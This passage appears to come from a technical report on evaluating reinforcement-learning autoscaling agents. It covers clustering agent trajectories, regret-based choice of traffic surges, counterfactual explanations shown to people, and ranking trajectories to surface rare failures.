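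6. Count the episodes that fall outside the known clusters, and compare failure rates inside and outside.

The boundary should apply to whole episodes, because if it left out 5% of each agent's trajectories and the four agents varied independently, 19% of ordinary episodes would have at least one agent outside it. The clusters should use actions rather than states, because a new surge produces new states by definition, even if the agents respond as before.

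Suppose a team plays 200 surge episodes. Three invented results show how to read the counts:

| Episodes outside | Failures outside | Failures inside | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 24 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) | Leaving the clusters is a useful warning |
| 60 | 9 (15%) | 21 of 140 (15%) | Unfamiliar behaviour is no riskier than familiar behaviour |
| 10 | 3 (30%) | 57 of 190 (30%) | The team mostly acts as usual, and often fails |

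The last result would worry an operator most, because an alarm for unfamiliar behaviour would miss 57 of the 60 failures. DTW makes such misses more likely, because it can make a late response look identical to a timely one.

Each team counts as one observation, because episodes from the same team reflect the same learned behaviour. If leaving the clusters made no difference, there would be only about a 1% chance that nine or more of the ten teams would have a higher failure rate outside them.

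Which surges agents train on matters as much as how many. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, all their regret-based methods learned the right goal even when the right and wrong goals called for different behaviour in only 1% of the original levels. The most advanced combination succeeded in all three tasks at every non-zero share they tried, down to 0.001%.

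Regret could also guide the choice of surges. There is little to learn from a team scoring 0.50 in a surge where no controller can exceed 0.55, but a score of 0.70 deserves a closer look if another controller reaches 0.95. The best possible score is hard to know, however. In the most successful combination, the researchers calculated it exactly for each maze. When they instead used the best return seen so far, one of their methods did worse on the keys and chests than ordinary training did. With a cloud service, the analyst could run several autoscalers on the same surge and use the best result, which would at least give a lower limit on the best possible score.

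KARMA's digital twin can replay surges with few resources, but its neural network would have to extrapolate how the cluster responds to traffic unlike any in its recordings. Some of the surges should therefore run on a real test cluster. KARMA also allows canary deployments, which test a policy in isolation before the full rollout and would provide further recordings.

### Showing people unfamiliar situations

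Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested whether people understand an agent better after seeing it in unusual situations. Their software pauses the agent, moves it somewhere it rarely goes, and lets it continue. In the study, the agent moved around four connected rooms. It had learned to reach its goal from one room but usually failed from the room used in the test.

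Participants watched ten recordings and answered ten questions. One group saw random recordings from the usual starting room. Another saw moments when the agent was most certain of its action, and a third saw the counterfactual trajectories.

| Task | Random | Most certain moments | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the agent's real behaviour from three videos | 4.0% | 14.6% | 36.4% |
| Predict whether the agent will succeed | 63.2% | 64.1% | 69.0% |

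The counterfactual trajectories were significantly better on the first task, but 36.4% is barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. The 4% result is more striking. One of the wrong videos always showed a successful agent, so people who had seen only successes may well have expected another. An operator who studies clusters of trajectories recorded under ordinary load could be misled in the same way.

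The groups did not differ significantly on the second task, in which each agent could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, a participant who always answered "fail" would have scored about 75%, better than any of the groups. The first task had only ten people per group. Frost and colleagues also used a hand-written program to reach the unusual places, which would be harder to provide for a cloud service.

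### Rare failures inside large clusters

Suppose a cluster contains 500 episodes, of which 495 have a resilience score of 0.95 and five have a score of 0.30. The average is 0.94, which hides the five failures. An analyst who watches three episodes at random has a 3% chance of seeing a failure, and one who watches the most typical episodes will probably never see one. Rajapakse and colleagues viewed the segments nearest each cluster's centre. They acknowledge that some of their clusters were large enough to hide rarer behaviours, and one of the clusters for a four-legged robot visibly contained at least two separate groups.

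Ranking trajectories by importance is a partial remedy. Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, start from an older measure of how much a decision matters, the gap between the expected returns of the best and worst actions in a state. They multiply this gap by an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal, and average the result over the trajectory:

importance = average over steps of (best action's value − worst action's value) × closeness to the goal

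The measure was tested on recordings collected throughout training. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the five top-ranked trajectories had an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. Used alone, the older measure picked trajectories with an average reward of 117, all of which ran to the 1,000-step limit.

The new measure is good at finding the best runs, but this makes it poorly suited to finding rare failures. If the gap between actions is 8, a step near the goal (closeness 0.9) scores 7.2, while an equally consequential step in a failing run (closeness 0.1) scores 0.8. Averaging also hides failures, because one disastrous decision among 99 trivial ones hardly changes the score. An analyst looking for failures would do better to drop the closeness term, use the highest-scoring step instead of the average, and rank the episodes within each cluster.

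However, the values are the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong in the situations it handles badly. If the estimates don't reflect the danger of a surge, they will be similar for adding a replica and doing nothing, so the fatal step will get a low score. Sorting the trajectories in each cluster by outcome avoids this problem. In the cluster of 500, the five failures would be at the top of the list.
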